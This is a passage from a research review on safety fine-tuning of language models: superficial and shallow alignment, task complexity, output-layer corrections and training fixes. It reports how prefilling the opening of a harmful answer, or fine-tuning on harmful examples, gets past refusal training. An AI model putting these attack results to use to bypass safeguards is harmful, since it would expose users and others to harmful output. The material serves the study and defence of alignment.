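Olmo 3's safety fine-tuning was brief compared with pretraining, but it used thousands of examples, while the monkeys had only a few hundred trials with each new map. By number of examples, fine-tuning looks more like the days of progressive training after which monkeys do acquire new patterns.

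The weakest premise is that the brain's limits carry over to language models. In the simulations, outside-manifold learning was hard because the error signal was poor or because corrections had to pass through a few channels. Fine-tuning normally has neither problem. During training, backpropagation calculates how a small change to each weight would affect the error, and gradient descent can then adjust all the weights at once. This resembles the condition in which Feulner and Clopath found no difference between the two kinds of map.

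Reinforcement learning is a partial exception because it estimates the direction of improvement from a sample of scored answers, which makes the estimate noisy. But that noise tends to average out over many samples, whereas Feulner and Clopath distorted the rule that translated cursor errors into errors for individual units. Methods that train only a small share of the weights are a more promising parallel, because restricting which connections could change did keep activity near the old manifold in Feulner and Clopath's networks.

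The architectures also differ. In motor cortex, one circuit produces a sequence of patterns, each dependent on the last, so existing connections limit which sequences are possible. A transformer has separate weights for each layer and passes each token through its layers once. It has a kind of loop through the text, because each token it generates becomes part of its next input.

Researchers can also observe more of a language model than of a brain. Sadtler and colleagues recorded only a tiny sample of motor cortex during one simple task, so patterns that looked familiar in that sample could have been new elsewhere in the brain. In an open language model, researchers can record every activation and vary the input widely. The resulting manifold will probably be much larger than the monkeys', so staying inside it is a less demanding condition.

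Gradient descent gives a better reason to expect reuse. In the worked example, the third activation and its multiplier both start at zero. Increasing either one alone would leave the score unchanged, so both gradients are zero and gradient descent never moves them. The second activation and its multiplier are already in use, so changing either can improve the score immediately. Real networks rarely contain exact zeros, and a weak path can grow, as the two weights that started at 0.1 did. But it grows slowly at first, and if an existing path is sufficient, training may succeed before the new path has much effect. This argument makes reweighting likely only where the base model already has a usable path to refusal, and whether it does has to be tested.

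### Neurofeedback in language models

In neurofeedback experiments, a person sees a score calculated from their own brain activity and tries to change it. Li, Xiong and colleagues (2025) gave Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 models a fairly direct version of this task in *Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and Control*. They chose a direction in the model's activations and labelled sentences 0 or 1 according to where the model's activations for each sentence fell along it. They then prompted the model with up to 256 labelled sentences and instructed it to imitate one of the labels.

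The models could shift their activations towards the requested label, and they had the most control along a direction that separated moral from immoral behaviour. Among directions chosen without regard to meaning, those that accounted for more of the natural variation in activations were easier to control. Li and colleagues conclude that the controllable directions span a space much smaller than the full activation space, and compare this with the finding of Sadtler and colleagues.

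A model that writes its own sentence can succeed by choosing suitable words, because a sentence about helping a neighbour produces "moral" activations in any model that reads it. Li and colleagues therefore also fixed the sentence in advance. The effects followed a similar pattern but were much smaller.

*In-Context Neurofeedback* (Aoki, Takatsuki and colleagues, 2026) argues that even this version leaves a loophole, because the activations could reflect the sentence the model was about to write before the researchers replaced it with another. Its experiment removed the labelled examples. Four models repeated one fixed sentence for 50 turns, saw a score after each turn, and were told to make the score as high as possible. The experiment measured both the activations and the models' own judgments of the sentence. In 45 of 120 combinations of model, dataset, layer and measure, the result moved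 significantly in the rewarded direction. All the effects were small and inconsistent across models and datasets.

In *Cross-Model In-Context Neurofeedback Reveals (Limited) Activation Control in LLMs*, Baldelli, Kozierok and colleagues (2026) had one model write sentences and scored another model's activations, to separate skill at the task from control over activations. Gemma-4-31B moved its own scores by 24 points on a 100-point scale after 20 turns, and Qwen3.5-27B moved its own by 11. Other models of similar skill moved those scores just as far, so the two models had no detectable advantage when writing for themselves. When the sentence was fixed, seven of ten models showed no control. For the other three, scores differed by 1.8, 1.1 and 0.4 points between sessions with instructions to raise the score and sessions with instructions to lower it.

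These later results weaken much of the parallel with the intrinsic manifold. The directions that Li and colleagues found easiest to control may be the ones that word choice affects most. The experiments also don't change the weights, because all the learning happens within one prompt. Li and colleagues point out that brain experiments that run for hours or days allow lasting changes in synapses, which they compare to updates of a model's weights. Neurofeedback through a prompt therefore provides little evidence about what fine-tuning can do.

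### What a direct test would look like

A closer equivalent of the monkey experiment would freeze the later layers of a language model and scramble the activations they receive. One version would shuffle the directions the model uses most, so that its existing patterns still controlled the output but with different effects. The other would make the output depend on directions the model barely uses. After matching the two for initial difficulty, the experimenter would fine-tune the earlier layers and count the training steps needed to recover performance. Such experiments are hard to find, though some studies come close.

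*Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) uses a tool that describes an activation in words and then rebuilds it from the description. If fine-tuning pushed activations outside the original model's range, a tool suited to that model should rebuild them less well. The tool rebuilt activations from fine-tuned versions of Qwen2.5-7B and two Gemma models at least as well as those from the originals, except for one version that specialises in code. For Llama-3.3-70B, however, reconstruction quality dropped substantially, and activations shifted the most on prompts related to the fine-tuning.

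This suggests reuse in most of the models, but the evidence is weak. A flexible tool might reconstruct patterns it was not trained on, and a small new component could greatly affect behaviour while barely changing average reconstruction quality.

*Understanding the Effects of Domain Finetuning on LLMs* (2025) compared which neurons were active in Llama 3, Qwen2.5 and Phi-3.5 models before and after fine-tuning on particular subjects. The patterns differed only slightly, and swapping activations between the two versions of a model indicated that corresponding regions had similar functions. But learning to refuse is a different task from learning a subject, and a refusal might depend on very few neurons.

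Both studies compare activations, as does centered kernel alignment (CKA), a common score for how similarly two networks arrange the same inputs. Knowing how a change in weights changes activations helps connect these comparisons to training. *Recoverable but Not Stationary* (2026) examined this in a Qwen model with half a billion weights on a set of yes-or-no questions. A single small training step shifted the activations in nearly the same direction that researchers find by comparing average activations. At least for small steps, then, training can act much like adding a direction to the residual stream. The question about the repertoire then becomes whether the base model already used that direction and whether anything downstream responded to it.

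## How much information post-training has to add

If post-training only makes a model use existing paths more often, it should need to add little information, whereas building new mechanisms would seem to require more. Researchers have therefore measured how little it takes to turn a base model into a useful assistant, and many have concluded from the small amounts that post-training is superficial.

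### The superficial alignment hypothesis

In *LIMA*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) proposed the superficial alignment hypothesis: a model learns almost all its knowledge and capabilities in pretraining, and alignment mainly shows it which format, of the many it has already learned, to use with people. They reasoned that if this is right, a small set of examples should be enough to align a model.

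"LIMA: Less Is More for Alignment" fine-tuned a LLaMA base model with 65 billion weights on 1,000 prompts and answers, about 750,000 tokens. Crowd workers then rated the model's answers to 300 new prompts at least as good as GPT-4's 43% of the time, and at least as good as those of DaVinci003, an OpenAI model trained with RLHF, 65% of the time.

In *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026) sort the evidence for the hypothesis by whether adapting a model takes few examples, few changed weights, or no changed weights. LoRA, a common fine-tuning method, is the standard example of changing few weights. It freezes the original weights and trains small matrices alongside them, which are usually less than 1% of the model's size.

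There is only weak evidence that a few examples are enough to make a model safe. A thousand good examples can apparently teach a model to answer questions without teaching it which ones to refuse. Only 13 of the LIMA examples involved a harmful request, and the fine-tuned model responded safely to 80% of 30 sensitive prompts but only six of the ten with malicious intent. Chen, Perin and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment*, later fine-tuned other models on the LIMA data and gave them 100 harmful requests. The share of answers with the worst harmfulness rating rose from 66% to 84% for Llama 2 7B and fell from 92% to 68% for Mistral 7B.

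Prompting gives much better results. In *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023) put the same 1,011-token prompt before every request to a base model. The prompt contained general instructions for an assistant and three sample exchanges. ChatGPT then rated the safety of the answers to 200 malicious requests from 1 to 5. The Llama 2 base model with 70 billion weights scored 1.50 with a bare template and 4.96 with the prompt, while the chat model scored 5.00. The base model still scored 4.88 when the only sample exchange left was about renewable energy, although the general instructions mentioned declining to answer.

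Prompting doesn't change the weights, so the base model could already do whatever it does when prompted. Llama 2 must therefore have had a usable path to refusal before any safety fine-tuning, though fine-tuning may still have built a different one.

Lin and colleagues also fed the 7-billion-weight chat model's answers to its base model, one token at a time. At 77.7% of positions, the base model ranked the chat model's token first, and at 92.2% it ranked that token in the top three. The tokens that differed were mostly stylistic, but they also included words that begin refusals, such as "sorry" and "cannot". A separate claim with a similar name, shallow alignment, concerns where in a response these differences fall.

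### Tasks that keep improving

The forum post *The Superficial Alignment Hypothesis is probably false* objects that Zhou and colleagues reported no benchmark results. Raters can prefer an answer because it sounds like an assistant's, and Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024) showed in *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis* how misleading their preferences can be. They fine-tuned one copy of Llama 3 8B on the 1,000 LIMA examples and another on 1,000 school maths problems. On new problems, the LIMA copy got 14.7% right and the maths copy 46.5%. Yet GPT-4o preferred the LIMA copy's answers 84.4% of the time.

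Raghavendra and colleagues then varied the number of examples for maths, coding, instruction following and questions that need several steps of reasoning. Performance $P$ rose with the number of examples $D$ roughly as

$$P\propto D^{1/b}$$

where $b$ is a constant fitted to each model and task. Each doubling of the data therefore multiplied the score by about the same factor. When they sorted the mistakes by type, formatting errors had mostly disappeared after 100 examples, but reasoning errors kept falling as they added more.

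They also tested whether post-training helps a model use facts it did not learn in pretraining. They took 100 news events that occurred after the model's training data ended and wrote questions that required combining each event with another fact. With the event in the prompt, the base model answered 34% of the questions correctly, while a copy fine-tuned on older multi-step questions answered 71% correctly.

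Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, also considers the hypothesis incomplete, because performance on many tasks levels off only after a lot of post-training. This is a good objection to the claim that a few examples are enough. It is a weaker objection to reweighting, since an existing path can also get stronger gradually, and a model that learns to break questions into steps may be using an ability it already had. Neither side said how to measure the "knowledge" and "capabilities" they were arguing about.

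### Task complexity

Vergara-Browne and colleagues replace these words with a number of bits. They define a task $T$ as a set of possible inputs, a set of possible outputs, a probability distribution $p$ over the inputs, and a function $S$ that scores an output. For school maths, $p$ covers word problems, and $S$ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. A program $\mathsf P$ has the expected score

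$$\mathrm{score}_T(\mathsf P)=\mathbb E_{x\sim p}\,[\,S(x,\mathsf P(x))\,]$$

The complexity of the task at performance $\delta$ is the length of the shortest program that scores at least $\delta$:

$$C(T_\delta)=\min_{\mathsf P}\{\mathrm{len}(\mathsf P):\mathrm{score}_T(\mathsf P)\ge\delta\}$$

A program that solves 90% of school maths problems from scratch would presumably be very long, because it would have to process English as well as do arithmetic. Conditional complexity lets the program use a model's weights $\theta$ without counting their length:

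$$C(T_\delta\mid\theta)=\min_{\mathsf P}\{\mathrm{len}(\mathsf P):\mathrm{score}_T(\mathsf P_\theta)\ge\delta\}$$

The difference, $C(T_\delta)-C(T_\delta\mid\theta)$, is the information that the model contains about the task. A model is $(b,\delta)$-adaptable to a task if a program of at most $b$ bits can get it to performance $\delta$, or formally, if $C(T_\delta\mid\theta)\le b$. The superficial alignment hypothesis then becomes the claim that pretrained models are adaptable, with a small $b$ and a high $\delta$, to many practical tasks that would be very complex without the model. Vergara-Browne and colleagues measure how performance changes with program length rather than setting cut-offs for "small" and "high".

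Nobody can compute these minimum lengths in general, but the length of any working program is an upper bound. The researchers built three kinds of program, one for each kind of evidence. The first kind contains training examples and fine-tunes the model on them when it runs, the second contains a small set of extra weights, and the third contains a prompt. All are Python scripts, and their lengths exclude standard software libraries.

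Text in a program takes up little space because the model can compress it. A token to which the model gives probability $q$ takes about $-\log_2 q$ bits, so predictable text adds almost nothing to the program's length. The size of the compressed examples also limits how much information fine-tuning can add, because anyone with the base model, the examples and the training code can reproduce the fine-tuned weights. For the largest maths dataset and the smallest model in the study, the limit is about 30 million bits. Storing one bit for each of that model's weights would take 3 billion bits, so counting changed weights can greatly exaggerate how much a model has learned.

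The experiments used SmolLM3, which has 3 billion weights, and the 7- and 32-billion-weight versions of Olmo 3. Without adaptation, the models solved 2.6% to 29.6% of the school maths problems in GSM8K. A program of 4,358 bits (545 bytes, mostly the script) raised the larger Olmo 3's score to 72.2%, and one of 151 kilobytes raised it to 78.4%. In English-to-French translation, a 3,992-bit program raised the smaller Olmo 3's BLEU score, which measures overlap with human translations, from 22.6 to 34.4.

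Including $\delta$ in the definition answers part of the critics' objection. A model can reach a good score with a short program and still need a much longer one for the last few points, so continued improvement doesn't contradict the revised hypothesis.

Vergara-Browne and colleagues also compared checkpoints from different stages of training. The pretrained Olmo 3 7B needed a program of about 5 million bits (625 kilobytes) to reach its best maths score and one of 25 million bits to reach its best score for following instructions. After post-training, lengthening the program beyond about 10,000 bits made little difference. They conclude that post-training shortens the program needed to reach the strong performance that pretraining made possible.

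Post-training also raised the highest score the model reached. The best program tried on the pretrained SmolLM3, of any length, solved 58.4% of the maths problems, while the post-trained model solved 82.8%. Some of this gain may come from exposure to similar questions, because the post-training data for both models included training data for these benchmarks. The "pretrained" checkpoints also appear to come from the end of the first training stage, before the later pretraining stages that strengthen mathematics and code, so some of the measured gain probably comes from those stages rather than from post-training.

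### What changing only the output layer can achieve

Chen and colleagues looked at where a change has to happen instead of how many bits it takes. They define superficial knowledge as whatever a model can gain by restyling its tokens, without any change to how it processes the text. To isolate it, they froze all the layers of a base model and trained only a correction $\Delta W$ to its output matrix, which converts the final activation into a score for each possible next token. They chose the correction that made the base model's predictions match the aligned model's as closely as possible:

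$$\min_{\Delta W}\sum_t D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(P^{a}_t\,\|\,\mathrm{softmax}((W_b+\Delta W)\,f_b(x_t))\big)$$

Here $P^a_t$ is the aligned model's distribution at token $t$, $f_b(x_t)$ is the base model's final activation, $W_b$ is its output matrix, and softmax turns scores into probabilities. Each cell below gives results for the base model, the base model with the correction, and the aligned model, in that order.

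| | Most harmful rating | Correct maths answers | True and informative answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 66% / 0% / 0% | 3.7% / 14.0% / 23.0% | 34% / 66% / 68% |
| Llama 2 13B | 80% / 0% / 0% | 6.6% / 22.6% / 32.4% | 23% / 55% / 71% |
| Mistral 7B | 92% / 12% / 6% | 22.4% / 27.7% / 44.0% | 33% / 64% / 75% |

The correction recovered all or nearly all of the safety gain, but for the two Llama models it recovered an average of 58% of the gain in maths. In one problem, the corrected model worked step by step like the aligned model but made a mistake adding three numbers. Chen and colleagues attribute the remaining gap to reasoning and the use of context, which a change to the output layer can't improve.

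A second version of the correction used only the base model's highest next-token scores. Chen and colleagues fitted it to the 7B Llama model and applied it to the 13B one, where the share of answers with the worst rating fell from 80% to 0%. The output scores of a model without safety training therefore seem to contain enough information to produce refusals. It is less clear how well the corrected models distinguished harmful requests from harmless ones, because none of the benchmarks measures refusals of harmless questions that sound dangerous.

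Since the layers were frozen, the models needed no new internal features to refuse these requests. But the correction could have made the word "sorry" depend on a direction that previously had no effect on it, which would count as a new causal step under the definitions used here. The result shows only that a change at the output is sufficient, whereas the real chat models went through training that could alter every layer.

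Vergara-Browne and colleagues dispute that the gap in maths reveals anything deep. When they trained only the output layer of Olmo 3 7B, the resulting programs were long and performed worse than those from their other methods. Llama 2 7B's output matrix has about 131 million entries, so a full correction stored at 16 bits per entry takes 262 megabytes. A change confined to the output layer can therefore be over a thousand times larger than the 151-kilobyte program.

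### Changing activations instead of weights

Another way to adapt a model is to leave its weights alone and add something to its activations as it runs. Adila, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Weight Updates as Activation Shifts*, worked out when this can replace fine-tuning. In many current models, an MLP block turns an activation $h$ into $W_d m$, where $m=\phi(W_g h)\odot W_u h$. The three $W$s are weight matrices, $\phi$ is a simple non-linear function, and $\odot$ multiplies two lists entry by entry. A small change to the weights changes the block's output by approximately

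$$\Delta W_d\,m+W_d\big[\phi'(W_g h)\odot W_u h\odot(\Delta W_g\,h)+\phi(W_g h)\odot(\Delta W_u\,h)\big]$$

A small shift $\Delta h$ in the incoming activation gives almost the same expression, with $W_g\,\Delta h$ and $W_u\,\Delta h$ replacing $\Delta W_g\,h$ and $\Delta W_u\,h$, but without the first term, $\Delta W_d\,m$. Shifting the activation after the block can supply the missing term. Adila and colleagues recommend shifting it after the block's output has joined the residual stream, so that the shift can also make up for changes in attention.

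Their method replaces the activation $h$ with $h+W_2\phi(W_1h)$ after every layer, where $W_1$ reduces $h$ to a few numbers (eight in the main experiments) and $W_2$ expands them again. In the main comparison, $\phi$ is the identity, so the shift is linear in $h$. On six benchmarks, which covered reading, common sense, mathematics and nested lists but not safety, the method's average score was within 0.2 to 0.9 percentage points of full fine-tuning, depending on the model, while training about 0.04% as many parameters.

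The equivalence holds only for small changes. Even then, the two methods can't express all the same functions, because the shift acts on the sum in the residual stream and can't always separate what the MLP block added from what was there before. Adila and colleagues often got better results by training weights and shifts together, as long as they forced the two to write to different directions.

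### From little information to reweighting

A new causal step can take very little information to describe. If a model's activations contain 4,096 numbers and fine-tuning adds a connection that reads one direction and writes to another, specifying the two directions takes 8,192 numbers, or about 16 kilobytes at 16 bits each. Nine such connections would fit into the 151-kilobyte program. Lindsey and colleagues hypothesise a connection from features for particular dangers to a general feature for harmful requests, which could be of this kind. The method of Adila and colleagues explicitly adds a small path like this after every layer.

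Reweighting can also take a lot of information. Setting separate strengths for 100,000 existing connections, at 16 bits each, would take 200 kilobytes without adding any new ones. We therefore can't tell from program length whether fine-tuning reshaped the computation or only reweighted existing paths.

It also leaves out how long a program runs. AlphaZero, DeepMind's game-playing system, learned chess from the rules by playing against itself. The rules and the training code are short, but training produced a great deal of computation that was absent from the network's random starting weights. A program that fine-tunes a language model on a few compressed examples could likewise produce internal changes much more elaborate than the examples.

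A short program can't supply a large body of arbitrary facts. This matters for safety because a model has to recognise many kinds of harm. Lin and colleagues gave Llama 2 70B a 543-token prompt with one sample exchange. Llama 2 has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, so each token takes at most 15 bits, and the prompt fits into about one kilobyte. That is far too little to list the dangers in the test requests, so the base model must have learned about most of them in pretraining. Fine-tuning could still have built a new mechanism to act on that knowledge.

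The one-kilobyte figure applies only to plainly malicious requests and a score that ignores unnecessary refusals. Under Vergara-Browne and colleagues' definition of a task, changing $p$ to include requests disguised to get past a refusal, or changing $S$ to penalise refusals of harmless requests, creates a different task. Their experiments cover mathematics, translation and instruction following, and do not measure the complexity of those safety tasks.

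## Why the effect of safety training sits in the first few tokens

Safety training changes a language model's predictions most in the first few tokens of a response. After that, the aligned model predicts much the same next tokens as its base model, even when the text so far is harmful. Researchers call this shallow alignment. It looks like evidence that safety training only reweights existing paths, since a model that only learns to open its answers differently may have learned little else. The strength of that evidence depends on why the pattern arises and what a change in the first few tokens implies about the model's computation.

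### Measuring the change token by token

Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, compared the base and chat versions of Llama 2 7B and Gemma 7B. They took 330 harmful instructions and used a model without working safeguards to write a harmful answer to each. They then gave both versions the same instruction and the same first part of the answer, and measured how differently the two predicted the next token:

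$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_{\text{aligned}}(\cdot\mid x,y_{<t})\,\|\,\pi_{\text{base}}(\cdot\mid x,y_{<t})\big)$$

Here $x$ is the instruction and $y_{<t}$ is the part of the harmful answer before position $t$. The divergence was much higher at the first few positions than at later ones.

A change at the start is enough to make a whole answer unlikely, because the probability of a harmful answer $h$ is a product:

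$$\pi(h\mid x)=\pi(h_1\mid x)\;\pi(h_{>1}\mid x,h_1)$$

Training can reduce the probability of a harmful answer's first token to nearly zero, yet leave the model almost certain to continue the answer if it does produce that token. Qi and colleagues tested this by supplying the opening of a harmful answer. The Llama 2 chat model continued harmfully 42.1% of the time after five supplied tokens and 57.0% after forty, but almost never gave a harmful answer when it wrote its own opening.

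Base models are just as easy to steer towards refusal. With no prefilled opening, the Llama 2 base model gave harmful answers to 68.6% of the instructions and the Gemma base model to 85.4%. When Qi and colleagues started the answer with "I apologize, but I cannot", the rates fell to 2.1% and 1.0%. With "I apologize" alone, both rates were about 14%. The Llama 2 chat model opens with "I cannot" or "I apologize" on 96.1% of these instructions, so safety training could have achieved most of its effect by making such openings more likely.

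So the base models could already continue a refusal. The experiment doesn't test whether they could identify which requests to refuse, because the researchers supplied the opening words for every request.

Qi and colleagues suggest that ordinary training data gives a model no reason to learn more than how to refuse in the first few tokens. In supervised fine-tuning, nobody writes an example response that begins with harmful instructions and then breaks off to refuse. In RLHF, the model is scored on its own answers, and once it reliably opens with a refusal, it almost never starts a harmful answer that it would need to recover from.

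Their first remedy adds the missing training examples, in which the model refuses after starting a harmful answer. They fine-tuned the Llama 2 chat model on 256 harmful requests, each with a refusal and a harmful answer. Half the time, the model had to refuse straight after the request, and otherwise after 1 to 100 tokens of the harmful answer. They also trained it on ordinary requests with its original answers, which preserved the rest of its behaviour. When the model was given the first five tokens of a harmful answer, the rate of harmful continuations fell from 42.1% to 2.8%. With forty tokens, it fell from 57.0% to 4.5%. Divergence from the base model also increased at later token positions. Attacks that rely on the wording of the request still worked, but less often, with the success rate of one falling from 36.5% to 18.4%.

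The other remedy protects the opening tokens when someone fine-tunes an aligned model for a new purpose, which can otherwise undo its safety training. Qi and colleagues multiplied the usual gradient at each position by

$$w_t=2\,\sigma\!\left(\beta_t\log\frac{\pi_{\text{aligned}}(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}{\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}\right)$$

The weight $w_t$ starts at 1 and shrinks as the new model $\pi_\theta$ makes a token more likely than the aligned model did, and it shrinks faster when $\beta_t$ is larger. $\beta_t$ is 0.5 for the first token, 2 for the next four and 0.1 after that. If fine-tuning makes a token 20 times as likely, its weight drops to about 0.005 at the third position but only to 0.85 at the thirtieth.

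After ordinary fine-tuning on 100 harmful examples, the Llama 2 chat model gave harmful answers 88.9% of the time, compared with 4.6% with the constraint. The constraint lowered accuracy in one of the harmless uses tested, school maths, where Llama 2 scored 37.4% with it and 41.7% without it. *Few Tokens, Big Leverage* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) later used a related constraint that protects a small set of safety-related words at every position.

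### What the training signal can reach

Young (2026), in *Why Is RLHF Alignment Shallow?*, argues that shallow alignment follows from the training objective itself. The analysis assumes that training minimises

$$\lambda\,\mathbb E_{y\sim P_\theta}[\mathrm{Harm}(y)]+D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P_\theta\,\|\,P_{\text{base}})$$

where $\mathrm{Harm}(y)$ scores a complete response from 0 to 1 and $\lambda$ sets how heavily harm counts against drifting from the base model. Two quantities determine how this objective affects position $t$. One is the conditional expected harm, $h_t=\mathbb E[\mathrm{Harm}(y)\mid y_{\le t}]$, which is the average harm over all the ways the model might continue after its first $t$ tokens. The other is the score function, $s_t=\nabla_\theta\log P_\theta(y_t\mid y_{<t})$, the direction in which to move the weights to make token $y_t$ more likely.

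The derivation starts from a standard identity for the gradient of an average:

$$\nabla_\theta\,\mathbb E[\mathrm{Harm}(y)]=\mathbb E\big[\mathrm{Harm}(y)\,\nabla_\theta\log P_\theta(y)\big]=\sum_t\mathbb E\big[\mathrm{Harm}(y)\,s_t\big]$$

The second step works because the log-probability of a response is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens. Since $s_t$ depends only on the text up to position $t$, we can replace $\mathrm{Harm}(y)$ with its average over continuations, $h_t$. The score function also averages zero over the possible next tokens, and when one of two quantities averages zero, the average of their product is their covariance. Hence

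$$\nabla_\theta\,\mathbb E[\mathrm{Harm}(y)]=\sum_t\mathbb E_{y_{<t}}\Big[\mathrm{Cov}_{y_t\mid y_{<t}}\big(h_t,\;s_t\big)\Big]$$

A position contributes to the gradient only if the choice of token there changes the expected harm, $h_t$. Young calls the position by which the harm is settled the "harm horizon". After it, $h_t$ is the same for every possible next token, so its covariance with anything is zero and those positions contribute nothing to the gradient.

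In a simple example, a response has three tokens and starts with "Sure" or "Sorry". It is harmful exactly when it starts with "Sure", and the other two tokens affect only the wording. At each position the model chooses between two tokens, and a single weight raises the log-odds of one of them. If that token has probability $p$, its score is $1-p$ and the other token's score is $-p$.

| Choice | Probability | Expected harm | Score | Product of the three |
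|---|---|---|---|---|
| First token "Sure" | 0.7 | 1 | 0.3 | 0.21 |
| First token "Sorry" | 0.3 | 0 | −0.7 | 0 |
| Second token "here", after "Sure" | 0.6 | 1 | 0.4 | 0.24 |
| Second token "the", after "Sure" | 0.4 | 1 | −0.6 | −0.24 |

The products add up to 0.21 for the first position and zero for the second and third. After "Sorry", every product is zero because the expected harm is zero whatever comes next. Training therefore makes "Sure" less likely as the first token and doesn't change the probabilities of later tokens given the ones before them.

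The objective's exact solution follows the same pattern. As in RLHF with a KL penalty, it reweights the base model's responses, here by a factor of $e^{-\lambda\,\mathrm{Harm}(y)}$. With $\lambda=5$, the probability of "Sure" falls from 70% to 1.5%, while "here" and "the" stay at 60% and 40%.

Young shows that when earlier tokens mostly but not fully determine the harm, the gradient at position $t$ is at most proportional to $\sqrt{I_t}$, where $I_t=\mathbb E[(h_t-h_{t-1})^2]$ measures how much the token at that position changes the expected harm. For small $\lambda$, the divergence from the base model at that position is at most proportional to $\lambda^2 I_t$. This would explain the falling divergence curve Qi and colleagues measured.

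The first token rarely settles completely whether a response will be harmful, so Young's conclusion that standard objectives "cannot produce deep alignment, regardless of optimization quality" is too strong. Suppose that "Sure" is followed by "but" and then a refusal 10% of the time, and otherwise by "here" and a harmful answer. The gradient is now 0.189 at the first position and 0.063 at the second. In the exact solution with $\lambda=5$, the probability of "but" after "Sure" rises from 10% to 94%. The standard objective favours recovery wherever recovery would still prevent harm, and a language model gives almost every continuation some probability.

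In practice, training may never get near that solution. By the time the probability of "Sure" has fallen to 1%, the gradient at the second position is 0.0009, a seventieth of what it was, because the model hardly ever reaches the point where "but" would help. This is a mathematical version of Qi and colleagues' explanation for why RLHF produces shallow alignment. On this explanation, alignment is shallow because of which responses the model produces during training, and developers can change those without a new objective.

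The result about divergence also assumes that each position has its own weights. A transformer uses the same weights at every position, so training that changes the prediction of the first token can also change later ones. Young argues that these late changes are irrelevant to safety and predicts that they won't make a model more likely to return to refusing. The proof gives little support for this prediction. It shows that the late changes don't correlate with expected harm, but no change past the horizon could, because expected harm is constant there. Training could still make refusal words more likely throughout the response.

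Young's own remedy adds a penalty whenever the model gives low probability to refusal words after a harmful opening. Past the horizon, this has a simple exact solution. If the base model would start to refuse at position $t$ with probability $p_0$, the new probability is

$$\sigma\big(\mathrm{logit}(p_0)+\mu\gamma^{\,t-1}\big)$$

where $\mu$ is the strength of the penalty and $\gamma$, at most 1, makes it fade with position. A total shift of 5 raises a 0.1% chance of recovery to 13%, and a shift of 10 raises it to 96%. The remedy depends on the base model having some tendency to recover, and the penalty it needs grows as that tendency gets weaker.

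### Predictable text

*When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (Lyu, Cai and colleagues, 2026) attributes the pattern to how predictable a response becomes once it has begun. After "I'm sorry, but I can't help with", a base model already assigns fairly high probability to what follows, so training on that text changes the model very little. For a token with probability $p$, the loss pushes up its raw score with a strength of $1-p$, which is 0.95 for a token the model gave 5% and 0.02 for one it gave 98%.

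They define autoregressive consistency as the property that, beyond some position $t_c$, the base model gives the next token of a training response a probability above $1-\epsilon$. Their definition of shallow alignment has two conditions:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p_{\text{data}}(\cdot\mid x,y_{:t})\,\|\,p_{\text{aligned}}(\cdot\mid x,y_{:t})\big)<\varepsilon_1\quad\text{for }0\le t<t_1$$

$$\big\lVert p_{\text{aligned}}(\cdot\mid x,y_{:t})-p_{\text{base}}(\cdot\mid x,y_{:t})\big\rVert<\varepsilon_2\quad\text{for }t>t_2$$

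Here $y_{:t}$ is the first $t$ tokens of the response and $p_{\text{data}}$ is the distribution of the training responses. The aligned model matches its training data up to $t_1$ and matches the base model after $t_2$. The definition sets no limit on $t_2$, so it fits the usual meaning of "shallow" only when $t_2$ is small compared with the response length.

Lyu and colleagues prove that, under autoregressive consistency and some smoothness conditions, supervised fine-tuning and DPO with small enough steps leave the late predictions close to the base model's. At late positions, the gradient of the predicted probabilities is at most proportional to $\sqrt{2\epsilon}$. This bound is small only if $\epsilon$ is small, but in their measurements of Llama 2 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, the probability of the next token rose sharply after the opening and then levelled off at around 0.5. At that level, the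 push on each token is still half its maximum, and a response has many more late tokens than early ones.

The account can still hold if the remaining uncertainty is mostly about wording. When a model's probabilities already match how often each wording appears in the training data, the gradients from different examples cancel, because the score function averages zero under the model's own distribution. The account then requires only that the base model continue refusals the way the training data does, which is a weaker condition than near-certainty.

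*Rethinking Deep Alignment Through the Lens of Incomplete Safety Learning* (Bach, Nguyen and colleagues, AAAI 2026) also attributes shallow alignment to gradients that concentrate on early tokens. The paper argues that early tokens influence every later prediction, so the weights behind them receive signals from many parts of the loss, while the signal from later tokens gets diluted as it passes through a longer context. This is the least convincing of the explanations, because a transformer has no separate weights for early tokens, and during training every position's prediction passes through the same number of layers.

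Their measurements are more useful. On harmful requests, the divergence between aligned and base versions of Llama 3.1 8B fell from about 1.8 at the start of the response to about 0.5 by the twentieth token. They also counted "base-favoured tokens", which have a higher probability under the base model than under the aligned one. Most were punctuation and formatting. Any two different distributions will produce some of these tokens, because probabilities add up to one. This weakens their case for treating the tokens as a sign that safety training is incomplete. The counts were also highest at the start of the response, where training had changed the predictions most.

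In all these accounts, training neglects the later tokens because of how the signal is distributed, not because there is too little data or the run is too short. The accounts differ on what makes the signal weak. When a response's harm is settled but its wording is still unpredictable, Young's gradient is zero, while supervised fine-tuning would still push the model towards the particular wording in its training data. When the next token is almost certain, both signals are weak, because a choice that hardly varies can't change the expected harm much either. For Bach and colleagues, the signal's strength depends only on the token's position.

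The explanations also apply to different kinds of training. Young's covariance describes reinforcement learning, in which the model learns from its own responses. Lyu and colleagues study supervised fine-tuning and DPO, which use fixed examples. Production models go through several of these stages, so more than one explanation may be right.

### Training that reaches further

In *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment*, Kumar, Smith and Yadav (2026) extended the effect of safety training without changing the DPO loss. They began with three chat models of 8 or 9 billion weights that other people had modified to remove refusals. For each training request, they checked whether the model's own answer was closer in meaning to the safe answer or the harmful one, and they used the difference to sort the examples from easy to hard. They trained the models in three stages of increasing difficulty,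 and introduced the harder examples gradually within each stage. After each stage, the current model became the new reference model.

To see how deep the effect went, they measured how much training suppressed each token of a harmful answer:

$$\delta(t)=\log\frac{\pi_{\text{before}}(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{after}}(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}$$

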